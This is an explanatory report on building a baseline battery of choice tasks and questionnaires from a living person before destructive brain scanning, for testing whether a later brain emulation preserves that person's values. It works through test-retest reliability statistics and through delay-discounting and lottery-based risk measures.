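# Recording a person's preferences and values before brain scanning, as a baseline for testing an emulation

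## Why a person's choices would be recorded before a brain scan

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. If the scan and the model were good enough, the running model (the emulation) would think, remember and choose much as the scanned person (the original) did. No human emulation exists. If one is ever made, somebody will have to check whether it still has the original's values, meaning what that person wanted, cared about and thought right. The most direct check is to compare the emulation's choices with choices the original made earlier, which works only if someone recorded them.

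An emulation is meant to be more than a likeness. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, separate emulation from simulation by what goes on inside the system. Treat the brain as having an internal state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f that also depends on the inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

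One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the other only if both also follow the same internal rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of their states. A program trained on someone's letters and questionnaire answers, as some earlier projects proposed, could at best simulate that person.

The definition, taken strictly, is too demanding for any model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a softer standard, in which the emulation may differ from the original if it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. This matters for values because someone who turns down a gamble on Monday may accept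 it on Thursday, and an emulation that contradicts Monday's answer may be doing nothing unusual for that person. Judging the emulation requires knowing how much the original's own answers varied, which takes more than one session with the original.

### Why the scan would destroy the brain

The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the Oxford workshop was that an emulation would need images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Researchers get that detail from dead tissue. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how they cut a brain sample into ultra-thin sections, image each one with an electron microscope, and use a computer to reconstruct the neurons and their connections. Gentler methods have problems. X-ray microscopes, for example, can image thicker pieces, but Sandberg and Bostrom report that the radiation needed for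 50-nanometre detail exceeds the level at which yeast cells appear to die.

Destructive scanning, in which technicians take the brain apart as they image it, avoids the problem because the tissue does not have to stay alive. Technicians could start immediately after death or use a cryogenically preserved brain, and they could freeze it, fix it with chemicals and image it at whatever energies are needed. Sandberg and Bostrom judge this the technologically simplest approach. They leave room for alternatives, such as tiny measuring devices that enter the living brain or the gradual replacement of its parts, but think that scanning a living brain without harming it looks hard by comparison.

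So the original would probably not be around afterwards to answer questions. Suppose an emulation gives a third of its savings to a stranger in the first month. Perhaps the original would have done the same, but if nobody put that kind of choice to the original before the scan, nobody can do it now. Letters, bank statements and the memories of relatives would survive, though they cover only the situations that happened to come up. (If harmless scanning did become possible, the original could sit the tests alongside the emulation, and the case for an earlier record would be weaker.)

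A brain scan can't replace a record of a person's preferences, because a map of the brain's wiring doesn't directly show what the person would choose. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, discusses the start-up Eon Systems' claim in March 2026 to have "uploaded" a fruit fly. It explains that such a map shows which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal at each contact is or how the contact changes with learning. Modellers have to predict or assume the rest. To learn a person's choices from a scan, one would have to run the model, and whether the model chooses as the person would is what the test is meant to find out. An independent record therefore has to come from the living person, who completes a set of choice tasks, dilemmas and questionnaires before the scan. This report calls that set the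 baseline battery.

Nobody needs such a battery yet. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses, the contacts between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and work at human scale remained at the proof-of-concept stage. Complete maps at that level existed only for small animals, including the fruit fly. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, credit to the HHMI Janelia research centre, Google and partners. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Schons, who works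 in the field, forecasts a human emulation "likely in the next few decades".

### Fidelity as a match between two profiles

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) is the main published proposal for testing an emulated person. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to brain emulation. They start from the engineering problem of deciding how finely to divide each neuron, how many bits to use for each number and how long to let software trace the wiring. Halving the time step of the computation typically doubles the work, but too long a step makes neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Missed connections could erase memories and leave the emulation with something like amnesia. More detail nearly always takes more computing, and there is no theory for deciding how much is enough.

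Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely its characteristics correspond to those of the real person. To measure it, the original takes a battery of standardised tests, and the scores form a profile. The emulation takes the same tests, and the closer its profile is to the original's, the higher the fidelity. Builders can then adjust the model to get the highest fidelity their budget allows. Linssen and Koene also propose tests of the simulated network itself, such as the pattern of intervals between a neuron's spikes, but the behavioural profile is the part that bears on a person's choices. They do not say when the original should take the tests, but if scanning destroys the brain, it has to be before the scan.

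The aim is for the emulation to match the original, so a higher test score can mean a worse match. If the original had dyslexia, the emulation should too, and one that reads fluently has failed the comparison. Applying the same rule to values can be uncomfortable. If the original was impatient and rather tight with money, an emulation that gave generously would count as less faithful, even if its friends preferred it. Comparison with an average person can help show that a model works like a human brain at all, but it would not help here, because an emulation could have ordinary values that differ from the original's.

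Linssen and Koene ask that each test pass two checks before anyone relies on it:

- **Reliability:** the results stay consistent whatever the time of testing, the examiner or the version of the test. One way to examine this is to split a test into two halves and compare the results on each.
- **Validity:** the test measures what it claims to measure, covers its subject properly and predicts how people do in the real world. Tests that claim to measure the same thing should also agree with one another.

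Both are harder to meet for values than for memory or reading. A person who knows what a test is for can inflate their generosity score, but few people can fake a better memory. Linssen and Koene note that people fake, exaggerate and answer carelessly, and that designers can include questions to catch inconsistent answers.

They note that no standard battery of tests exists and that nobody has established which scores would be good enough, and they describe even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. Any battery samples only a few hours of behaviour, and two people could match on every item and still differ on something it left out. They also expect uploading itself to change a person's desires and goals, so they see a case for a first round of tests directly after the upload.

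The listed tests are mostly cognitive and include mazes, mental rotation, memory for figures and letter sequences, vocabulary, card sorting, planning puzzles and attention. The list also covers manual dexterity, personal memories, professional aptitude and even questionnaires about mystical experience. Social cognition and prosocial behavior (acting for the benefit of others) get a single sentence that names no particular test. Patience, willingness to take risks, fairness and moral judgment are not listed.

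Cognitive tests are a reasonable place to begin, since psychologists have used and refined many of them for decades. But if builders tune a model to raise its fidelity score, and the score covers only memory and reasoning, they have no incentive to spend money on whatever brain mechanisms sustain a person's affections or sense of fairness. A cheaper model that remembers everything but cares about different things would score very well. A battery for values therefore has to keep the cognitive tests and add tests of the person's choices.

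### What would count as the same person

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, set out successive levels of success for an emulation, starting with a parts list of the brain. Four of the levels concern an individual mind. The last column below shows what a record of the original person's choices could contribute to each of these four. That column goes beyond the roadmap, which does not mention values at this point.

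| Level | What the emulation has to achieve | What a record of choices could add |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Its activity is characteristic of one particular brain and resembles that brain more than any other. It keeps most of the person's memories and skills. | Evidence on whether the resemblance extends to what the person chose |
| 6a. Social role-fit or person emulation | It can fill a social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, outsiders who know the person cannot tell its responses from the original's. | A fixed set of questions, in place of acquaintances' impressions |
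| 6b. Mind emulation | It has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have produced. | Very little, since choices do not reveal whether there is experience behind them |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | It is correctly described as a continuation of the original mind, either the same person or a surviving successor. | Something, if survival depends partly on keeping one's values |

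Sandberg and Bostrom found levels 6a to 6c poorly understood and hard to measure, and concentrated on levels 1 to 5. Level 5 is easier to test than levels 6a to 6c, but its wording is too loose for testing whether a person's values have been preserved. An emulation could resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else, because the two share a lifetime of memories, and still have become noticeably crueller. The roadmap also contains a small forerunner of the baseline battery. In the section on emulating snails or insects, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if the animal learned a response before the scan, researchers could check whether the emulation retains it.

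Koene (2025) argues in *From Structure to Self* that success in medical uses means demonstrating both cognitive capabilities and a preserved subjective sense of self. Tests of both could still miss a change in values. An emulation might solve every puzzle and sincerely report feeling like its old self, yet be unable to notice that it now wants different things. Many people change their minds over the years and remember having held the new view all along. A record made before the scan would allow a comparison that does not depend on the emulation's opinion of itself.

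### Preferences and faults

Such a record can contain two kinds of evidence. A stated preference is what a person says they value or would choose, and a revealed preference is what their actual choices show they favour. For example, a man may tell his friends that he would much rather take the train than fly, but book the flight every time he is offered both at about the same price. Both preferences are part of who he is. An emulation that took the train every time would match what he says but not how he behaves, so the baseline has to capture both kinds of preference, including where they differ.

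When an emulation's answers differ from the original person's, the cause may be a motivational error or a cognitive one. A motivational error changes what the emulation wants or cares about but leaves its reasoning and memory intact. A cognitive error is a fault in memory, attention, comprehension or reasoning. For example, if a woman rang her brother every Sunday, an emulation of her with a motivational error might know that it is Sunday, remember his number and understand that he is waiting, but not feel like ringing. An emulation with a cognitive error might be as fond of him as ever but lose track of what day it is.

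If an emulation stops calling its brother, he cannot tell whether it has forgotten to or no longer wants to. A test battery that records only choices would have the same problem, because someone who can no longer follow the arithmetic of a gamble will choose oddly without having a new attitude to risk. This is the best reason for including cognitive tests of the sort Linssen and Koene list alongside the choice tasks. If an emulation's memory and comprehension match the original's but its choices do not, a motivational error becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one, since the cognitive tests may have missed something.

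No human emulation exists to test these methods on, so the evidence has to come from people retested after weeks or years, patients and drug studies. Applying those results to an emulation is an extrapolation. The first four steps below need to be finished before the scan, while the person can still come back for another session.

1. Choose the measures, keeping those consistent enough to describe one person and not only the average of a group.
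2. Run the sessions with the original, more than once, in a way that limits rehearsal and faking.
3. Fit the choices with a mathematical model that separates what the person wants from the random variation in their choosing.
4. Check, on living people whose motivation has changed, that the battery picks up a fault of that kind.
5. Give the emulation the same battery and compare any differences with the original's own variation between sessions.
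6. Work out which of the remaining differences the original would also have shown after moving into the emulation's circumstances.

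## How consistent a measure must be to describe one person

The original person's answers would vary from one session to the next, so a baseline battery needs measures on which that variation is small, and whoever scores the emulation needs to know its size. Psychologists have published many figures on the consistency of their tests, but they usually calculate them to find out how well a test tells people apart, rather than how much one person's answers vary.

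### Three meanings of "stable"

A measure can be called stable if people keep their positions relative to one another, if the group's average stays the same, or if each person gives much the same answer twice. The imaginary example below shows how much Ann, Ben and Cara each give a stranger out of £10 on two occasions.

| What happens | First session (Ann, Ben, Cara) | Second session | Correlation | Change in average | Largest change in one person |
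|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes more generous | £2, £5, £8 | £4, £7, £10 | 1 | +£2 | £2 |
| Ann and Cara swap places | £2, £5, £8 | £8, £5, £2 | −1 | none | £6 |
| Three near-identical givers | £4.90, £5.00, £5.10 | £5.10, £5.00, £4.90 | −1 | none | 20p |

When everyone becomes more generous, the correlation is perfect, although all three people have changed. When Ann and Cara swap places, the average is unchanged, although two people have reversed their behaviour. The near-identical givers have the worst possible correlation, although nobody's giving has changed by more than 20p.

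Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, distinguish relative stability, in which people keep their rank within the group, from absolute stability, in which the group average stays steady. They gave 23 students in Mexico City the same three choice tasks on three occasions, with hypothetical rewards that were delayed, uncertain or required walking. Relative stability was moderate for the delay and probability tasks, and the averages held fairly steady on all three. Neither result shows how much one student's choices varied from session to session, which is what a comparison with an emulation depends on.

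### From a correlation to one person's margin

The most common index of test-retest reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it as a ratio of variances:

ICC = V(people) / [V(people) + V(sessions) + V(error)]

V(people) is the variance between individuals. V(sessions) is the variance from shifts that affect the whole group, such as everyone speeding up with practice. V(error) is the remaining variance, from unsystematic changes in which some people's scores go up and others' go down. By commonly cited standards, a reliability of 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent. Some researchers ask for at least 0.7, and ideally 0.9, before using a cognitive task to develop treatments.

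An ICC has no units, so it can't show how many pounds or milliseconds a person's score is likely to be out by. The standard error of measurement (SEM) can, because it is the square root of V(error) and comes in the units of the test. If the group as a whole does not shift between sessions, the formula above rearranges to

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the reliability. A person's score lands within one SEM of their true score about 68% of the time.

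The original's score and the emulation's score would each carry this error. Variances add, so the error in the difference between them is √2 times the SEM, and if errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that. This gives the smallest detectable change (SDC):

SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM, or about 2.77 × SEM

At a reliability of 0.67, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 0.57 SD and the smallest detectable change (SDC) is 1.59 SD. Someone who started in the middle of the population would have to move above about 94 in every 100 people before the change could be distinguished from measurement error. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural measures of risk-taking. At that reliability the SDC is 2.40 SD, and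 the same person would have to move above more than 99 in every 100.

These margins are so wide that if the laboratory mixed up its files and compared the original person with a stranger, the test would usually miss the mistake. If scores are normally distributed, a measure with a reliability of 0.67 would catch it about 26% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.25 about 9% of the time. The SDC would also flag 5% of people who had not changed, so a perfect emulation would produce about one false alarm on average across a battery of twenty measures.

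### What repetition buys

Averaging several sessions cancels some of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k sessions:

r(k) = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Four sessions raise reliability from 0.67 to 0.89. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.8 takes twelve sessions, which is a lot to ask of someone preparing for a brain scan. The table shows how the margin would change if the original and the emulation each completed four sessions. All margins are in SDs of single-session scores.

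| Reliability of one session | SDC, one session each | Chance of flagging a stranger | SDC, four sessions each | Chance of flagging a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.40 SD | 9% | 1.20 SD | 20% |
| 0.40 | 2.15 SD | 13% | 1.07 SD | 31% |
| 0.67 | 1.59 SD | 26% | 0.80 SD | 52% |
| 0.80 | 1.24 SD | 38% | 0.62 SD | 63% |

Both the original and the emulation have to complete the extra sessions. If the original completes four and the emulation only one, the SDC at a reliability of 0.67 falls from 1.59 to 1.26 SD. More baseline sessions could never bring it below 1.13 SD, because the emulation's single score would still have its full measurement error. The emulation can do more sessions later, but the original's number of sessions is fixed once the scan has happened.

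Longer sessions can partly make up for having fewer of them. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) tested more than 250 people on a battery of cognitive tasks over several days and found that reliability improved with the number of trials. But a person's mood that day can affect every trial in a session, and the paper concluded that data from more than one session may be necessary to capture a lasting trait.

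Testers can also combine different measures of the same thing. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, reduced 129 scores from behavioural tasks to five underlying factors. When 150 of the participants repeated the battery, the factor scores were more reliable than the individual task scores. This suggests using several short tasks in a baseline battery to measure a trait such as patience, then combining the results into one score, though that score could miss a change confined to one task.

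### What the formulas assume

The SDC assumes the same measurement error for everyone. Suppose the SEM for a group is £1, so that the margin is £2.77. A woman whose SEM is £2 will exceed the margin about a third of the time even if she hasn't changed. A man whose SEM is 25p could shift by £2, an extraordinary change for him, and the test would still count him as unchanged.

The formulas also assume that nobody truly changes between the two sessions. If some people do, the calculation counts their change as error, which lowers r and widens the margin. Bagaïni and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a model with separate terms for random error, the share of variance open to change and the speed of that change. They could do this because they had repeated answers from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running panels. One person's baseline will never hold enough data for that, so its planners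 have to choose a gap between sessions long enough for ordinary moods to vary but short enough that the person's outlook probably hasn't changed.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that errors in different sessions are independent. A person who remembers last week's answers and repeats them will look more consistent than they are. The extra sessions would then add little information, and the margin would be too narrow.

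Reliability, r, depends on the group tested as well as on the test, because V(people) is in the formula. The same questionnaire will have a higher r in a varied group than in a group of people who think alike, even if every individual is equally consistent in both. An SEM calculated from a published r should therefore use the SD from the same study.

### Tasks against questionnaires

The largest direct comparison of tasks and questionnaires comes from research on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. In *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) reviewed the earlier literature and then retested 150 of the 522 people they had recruited online. According to the team's poster, *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2017),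 the battery contained 37 cognitive tasks and 23 questionnaires, and people repeated it after 60 to 228 days, with an average of 115.

Questionnaire scores had high test-retest reliability and task scores did not, both in the literature and in the new data. Eisenberg and colleagues, who worked with the same participants, report average ICCs of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. The ICCs also varied more among tasks (standard deviation 0.21) than among questionnaires (0.06). By the usual naming, the form of ICC they used describes the mean of the two sessions. Inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives lower reliabilities for a single session, roughly 0.67 for questionnaires and 0.29 for tasks.

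A baseline battery needs tasks as well as questionnaires. Questionnaires mostly collect stated preferences, and Eisenberg and colleagues found that task and questionnaire scores in their battery were largely unrelated, so one can't stand in for the other. A person may also describe themselves the same way twice because they have a settled idea of themselves, and an emulation with intact memories would probably inherit that idea whether or not it still fitted. Enkavi and colleagues traced the gap in reliability between tasks and questionnaires to differences in between-person variance. People's task scores were too alike for the tasks to rank them reliably, which doesn't show how steady each person was.

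### The reliability paradox

Experimental psychologists like tasks on which everyone behaves the same way. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a colour word is printed, and they are slower when the word and the ink disagree. *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) uses this as an example of an effect that is easy to demonstrate even in small samples yet often has low test-retest reliability. Hedge and colleagues named this the reliability paradox. A small spread between people makes an average effect easier to detect, because that spread is part of the noise when conditions are compared. But the spread between people is also the numerator of the ICC, so a small spread lowers reliability. Experimenters who kept the tasks with the most dependable effects have therefore unintentionally kept tasks that are poor at ranking people.

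To see how bad the problem was, they ran three studies, which recruited 50, 62 and 42 students. The studies used seven well-known tasks, which students did in two 90-minute sessions three weeks apart. In one of these, the flanker task, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. Each student did 720 trials per session, and the main score was the flanker cost, which is how much slower they were when the surrounding arrows pointed the opposite way.

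In the first study the flanker cost had an ICC of only 0.40 and an SEM of 15 milliseconds. The students' plain reaction times on the misleading trials had a higher ICC, 0.66, but also a larger SEM, 32 milliseconds. The reaction times were therefore better at ranking people but had about twice as much error for each person. On another task, which used large letters made up of small ones, the usual preference for the large letters was robust and similar in size in both sessions, yet its ICC was zero.

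To check whether the students had changed over the three weeks, Hedge and colleagues compared the two halves of each session, and odd-numbered trials with even-numbered ones. For most of the key measures, reliability within a session was about as poor as reliability between sessions. They concluded that the differences between students were too small compared with the fluctuations in measurement.

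A low ICC alone is therefore no reason to drop a measure from a test of an emulation. Consider a question about whether one would injure a child for money. Nearly everybody refuses every time, so the question can't rank people, and its reliability as a correlation is close to meaningless. Yet an emulation that accepted the money would be giving the strongest sign of failure in the battery. A refusal, however, does little to show that the emulation matches the original, because almost any ordinary person's emulation would also refuse. A battery needs items like this to catch gross departures, and items on which people differ widely to check that the emulation has this person's values and not merely normal ones.

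Designers can make some tasks better at showing differences between people. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), researchers adjusted the difficulty of flanker and Stroop-type tasks and added a feature that pushed people to process the conflicting information. Over five experiments, a flanker task and a combined task gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials each. These tasks tested attention, but choice tasks can use the same approach by offering amounts and odds that lead people to choose differently.

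Poor reliability would also make it harder to check the battery on patients whose motivation has changed. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that unreliable scores weaken differences between groups, although some psychologists have written that low reliability does no harm in group comparisons. In the simplest case the standardised difference is multiplied by √r, where r is the reliability, so when r is 0.25 a real gap between patients and healthy volunteers would look half its true size. The battery might then seem unable to detect a motivational fault when its scores were only noisy.

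### Estimating one person's variation directly

The cleanest solution is to ignore other people and calculate the original's variation from the original's own sessions. With k scores x₁ to x(k) and their mean m, the estimate is

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x(k) − m)²] / (k − 1)

and its square root, s, takes the place of the SEM. This drops the assumption that everyone is equally noisy, and it works for a task with an ICC of zero.

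A few sessions give only a rough estimate of how much a person's answers vary. After four sessions, with normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the person's true variation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times s. The analyst therefore has to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier. A single emulation score would have to differ from the original's average by about 3.6 s to stand out after four baseline sessions, or by about 2.4 s after ten. If someone gives the same answer in all four sessions, s is zero and the formula would wrongly treat any change as a fault.

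Ten or more sessions are possible, because people can do short tasks on their phones. In two studies, of 21 and 70 people, Hachenberger tested participants repeatedly in daily life and directly estimated the within-person reliability of their scores over time. It was poor for the Stroop task and moderate to good for the go/no-go task, in which people press a key for most stimuli and hold back for a few. How reliably frequent testing tracks changes in a person therefore depends partly on the task.

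### Whether better statistics recover the lost reliability

Tasks have low reliability partly because of how researchers calculate the scores. They usually average each person's trials into one number per session and then correlate the numbers between sessions. Each average still contains some trial-to-trial noise, which lowers the correlation. A hierarchical model instead represents each person as having an underlying tendency that varies around the group's average, with single trials varying around that tendency. Researchers can then estimate how well the underlying tendencies agree between sessions with the trial noise removed.

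Snijder (2022), in a preprint later published as *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, compared the two approaches on the Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control battery, a set of tasks designed with individual differences in mind. Reliability looked poor by the traditional measures, including the ICC, but was good to excellent for almost all tasks and conditions in the hierarchical Bayesian models.

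That is real evidence that people are steadier than their raw scores, and it weakens any claim that behavioural tasks pick up nothing lasting about a person. How much it helps with one emulation is less clear, since a high correlation between underlying tendencies doesn't make any one person's tendency easy to pin down from a short session. In the simplest hierarchical model, the best estimate for a person is

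estimate = group average + r × (own score − group average)

This calculation pulls extreme scores towards the average. With r at 0.25, someone who scores 2 SD above the average gets an estimate of 0.5 SD above it. The calculation shrinks the original's score, the emulation's score and the error in each by the same factor, so it doesn't make a difference between them any easier to detect.

A model can improve the measurement of a single person in two ways. One that uses the whole pattern of responses, including their timing, can get more information from each session than an average can. A hierarchical model can also steady the estimate of how noisy the person is by combining four of their own sessions with what is typical of other people, so that four identical answers no longer imply zero variation. This second use looks more valuable for a baseline battery, though it partly assumes that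 people are equally noisy and will work least well for people who are unusually erratic or steady. Analysts would also have to fit the model to the original's sessions before adding the emulation's. If they entered all the sessions as one person's, the model would pull the two sets of scores together and hide some of the difference between them.

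## Measuring patience and willingness to take risks

Patience and willingness to take risks are sensible preferences to record first. Researchers have retested both in thousands of people, usually with choices about money, and can express each as a single number. Patience has been fairly steady across retests. Willingness to take risks is harder to measure, because people who seem bold on one test often seem cautious on another.

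### Patience, choice by choice

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's value to a person as the wait for it grows. Someone who discounts steeply would take a small sum today over a much larger one next year. To measure this, a tester offers a smaller sum now or a larger sum later, and changes one of them until the person finds the two about equally good. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024) describes a version that starts with $100 now or $100 in 30 days. People generally take the money now. The tester then offers $90 now, and keeps lowering the immediate sum until the person prefers to wait. The indifference point is halfway between the last immediate sum the person took and the first one they turned down.

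Escobar and colleagues used a quicker procedure, with six choices at each of five delays from two weeks to three years. The immediate sum starts at half the later one, goes up whenever the person chooses to wait and goes down whenever they take the money. In the usual version, each change is half the size of the one before. A woman choosing between money now and £100 in 180 days might answer like this:

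| Choice | Offered now | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50.00 | Wait |
| 2 | £75.00 | Take it now |
| 3 | £62.50 | Wait |
| 4 | £68.75 | Take it now |
| 5 | £65.63 | Wait |
| 6 | £67.19 | Either |

The sixth sum, about £67, counts as her indifference point. The hyperbolic formula turns it into a rate:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what the delayed reward is worth to her now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is her discount rate. Rearranged for k, it gives

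k = (A/V − 1) / D = (100/67 − 1) / 180 ≈ 0.0027 per day

A larger k means less patience. The reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, which for her is about a year. A full test repeats the procedure at the other delays and finds the k that best fits all the indifference points.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's choice can reverse when both payments are delayed by the same amount. At her rate, £100 in 180 days is worth £67 now, so she would take £70 now instead. If the tester delays both payments by a further year, the £70 is worth £35 to her and the £100 is worth £40, so she would wait for the £100. A formula that discounts by the same percentage every day cannot produce this reversal. The emulation should therefore be offered the same sums at the same delays as the original, because its answers to a different set could differ without any fault in the emulation.

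The formula doesn't fit everyone, so some analysts add a second parameter, s, which changes the shape of the curve (V = A / (1 + kD^s)). Others skip the formula and measure the area under the line through a person's indifference points. Most analysts compare people on the logarithm of k, because a few people discount far more steeply than the rest, which skews k.

### How steady patience is

The reliability of 0.67 used in the earlier calculations is typical of discounting tasks. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 39 samples from 30 publications and found a correlation of 0.67 between sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.72. Reliability was highest for delayed rewards, adult participants, money and retests within a month. Average discounting hardly changed between sessions.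 The mean change was 0.05 of a standard deviation of the individual changes, well within what chance could produce.

Discount rates stay fairly stable over longer gaps between tests. Kirby (2009) tested intervals from five weeks to a year and found a correlation of 0.71 between log discount rates measured a year apart. *Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) reports two-year correlations of 0.67 for people first tested at 16 and 0.76 for those first tested at 18, even though people change quickly at both ages and the groups became slightly more patient on average. A baseline recorded some months before the scan would probably still be current for an adult whose life had been uneventful since.

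An emulation would take its tests in some kind of virtual setting. The closest check on whether that matters is *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* (Bruder, Scharer and Peters, 2021). The researchers tested 34 people on three days, once in an ordinary laboratory, once in a virtual café and once in a virtual casino. In each session, participants made 96 choices between €20 now and a larger sum up to 122 days later. The reliability of log k, which measures how steeply a person discounts delayed rewards, was good to excellent, and the differences between settings were mostly small and followed no clear direction. The participants still had their own bodies and took the headset off afterwards, so the result shows only that a change of surroundings need not disturb the measure.

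Changing the delays matters far more. In *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 63 students in Shanghai three discounting tasks. In one, sounds stood for the size of the reward and the number of seconds to wait. The other two used written offers, one with delays in seconds and one with delays in days. The students mostly kept their rank across tasks, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two tasks with short delays and 0.54 between the two written ones. But the discount rate per second in the short tasks was about the same size as the rate per day in the long one, so a wait of ten seconds put people off roughly as much as a wait of ten days. A person's k therefore applies to a particular range of delays. If an emulation ran faster than real time, the testers would have to decide whether "30 days"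 means calendar days or days the emulation lives through.

Patience also depends on the kind of reward. Rasmussen and colleagues review studies in which people discounted food, drugs and sex more steeply than money, although those who were impatient about one tended to be impatient about the others. Deliberate attempts to shift discounting, such as having people vividly imagine their future, usually have small effects, under 0.2 standard deviations, so an unusual mood on the day of testing probably wouldn't make an emulation look like a different person on this measure.

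### Lottery lists

Testers can use almost the same method for risk. Escobar and colleagues offered their students a certain sum or a chance of 3,000 pesos, and replaced the delay in the formula with the odds against winning (3 to 1 for a 25% chance). Scores from the three sessions correlated with one another at 0.38 to 0.61, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for delay. *Reliability and validity of behavioral‐economic measures*, a review of 34 studies, likewise found delay discounting stable over time but noted exceptions for tasks with uncertain rewards.

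Economists more often use a list of lotteries. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) asked people to choose between two options in each of ten rows. Option A is fairly safe because it pays either $2.00 or $1.60. Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | A's average payoff minus B's | ρ at which A and B are equally attractive |
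|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | None, since B pays more for certain |

Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose A four times and then switch to B. Anyone who switches later is giving up money on average to avoid the risk of 10 cents. The last column expresses this as a number, ρ, from a standard formula for the value of money to a person:

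u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

If ρ is 0, each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so the person is neutral about risk. If ρ is 0.5, value grows with the square root of the money. In row 6, the average square root is then 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 for A and 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30 for B, so the person chooses A. In row 7, the averages are 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so they choose B. They choose A, the safer option, six times, which shows that their ρ is between 0.41 and 0.68.

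A single list like this is a crude record of one person. In Holt and Laury's low-payment rounds, about three-quarters of people made four, five or six safe choices. If those proportions held generally, two random strangers would differ by no more than one safe choice about 57% of the time. An emulation could therefore score within one choice of its original even if it resembled them no more than a stranger does.

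The list has two useful built-in checks. Choosing A in the last row means taking $2.00 over a certain $3.85, which suggests that the person misread the question or lost track of it, rather than that they prefer safety. Switching from B back to A is inconsistent with a settled preference and is a sign of choice noise. In the first round, 28 of 212 participants switched back, and in the last round only 14 did.

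### The balloon and the single question

In the balloon task, a player pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a little money with each pump. The player can stop at any time and keep the money, but loses that round's money if the balloon bursts first. The score is usually the average number of pumps. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, the player makes the most money on average by stopping at 64.

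Nobody tells players that stopping at 64 pumps earns the most on average, and most people at first stop well short of that. How much they pump depends on how they learn from the bursts as well as on how they feel about risk. An emulation with a slight learning fault could therefore look timid, and an original who came back for a fourth session would know the balloons much better than on the first day.

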